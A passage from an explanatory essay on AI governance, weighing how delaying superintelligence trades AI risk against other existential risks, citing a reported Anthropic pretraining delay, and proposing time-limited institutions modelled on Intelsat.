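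Waiting also leaves humanity exposed to other dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks, and to raise it if the risk from AI is low. Delay can raise the total because a safe superintelligence could reduce most of the other risks, including those from engineered organisms and advanced nanotechnology.

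Suppose a superintelligence built today would have a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, and each year of delay reduces that chance by a twentieth of its current level. The first year of delay lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points. If other dangers add 0.1 points a year until a safe superintelligence ends them, delay lowers the total risk for a little over 30 years, after which each extra year adds more risk than it removes. If the initial chance were only 1 percent, the first year would lower it by just 0.05 points, and any delay would raise the total risk. This calculation leaves out the possibility that computer chips accumulate during the delay, making progress more abrupt when it resumes.

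On 30 November 2026, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic also planned to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Its smaller-scale research continued.

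*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Under the invented numbers in the illustration above, three days would lower the risk from AI by about 0.004 percentage points. With more than eight billion lives at stake, that is equivalent to saving a few hundred thousand people. The true benefit depends on what Anthropic does with the six weeks and on whether other companies follow. A company that pauses alone may mostly lose ground to less careful rivals, as Vinge expected of bans on superhuman machines. Postponing dangerous capabilities by years would require most of the leading developers to take part in the delay.

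### What cannot wait

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that people cannot put off every decision until they know more. If AI compresses decades of progress into a few years, governments will face many hard decisions at once, far faster than their institutions were designed to handle. By default, they will have no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. Future AI could help with some decisions, but others will come before that help is available or will become irreversible early on.

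Their examples include the rights of digital beings, the ownership of resources in space, and the use of AI to improve public reasoning instead of distorting it. People can prepare for these without predicting how a singularity will turn out. Lawyers can propose rules for sharing what is found on an asteroid without knowing which company will reach it first. Such preparation is useful in many possible futures, though rules written too early could make mistakes hard to correct.

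One way to reduce that danger is to make new institutions temporary. *How to make the future better* recommends that laws and organisations for governing superintelligence should lapse after a set period unless people renew them. Its model is Intelsat, the American-led international project that built the first global system of communications satellites. Governments founded Intelsat under interim agreements in 1964 and replaced these agreements with permanent ones in 1973, after they had seen how the system worked.

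Renewal gives better-informed people a say without requiring anyone to stop work, so it complements delay. It also requires little foresight from the founders, who only have to expect that their successors will know more than they do. Intelsat's members could still negotiate freely after nine years, but an organisation that controlled a superintelligence might by then be strong enough to ignore its own expiry date. The founders would therefore have to ensure from the start that somebody else could enforce it.
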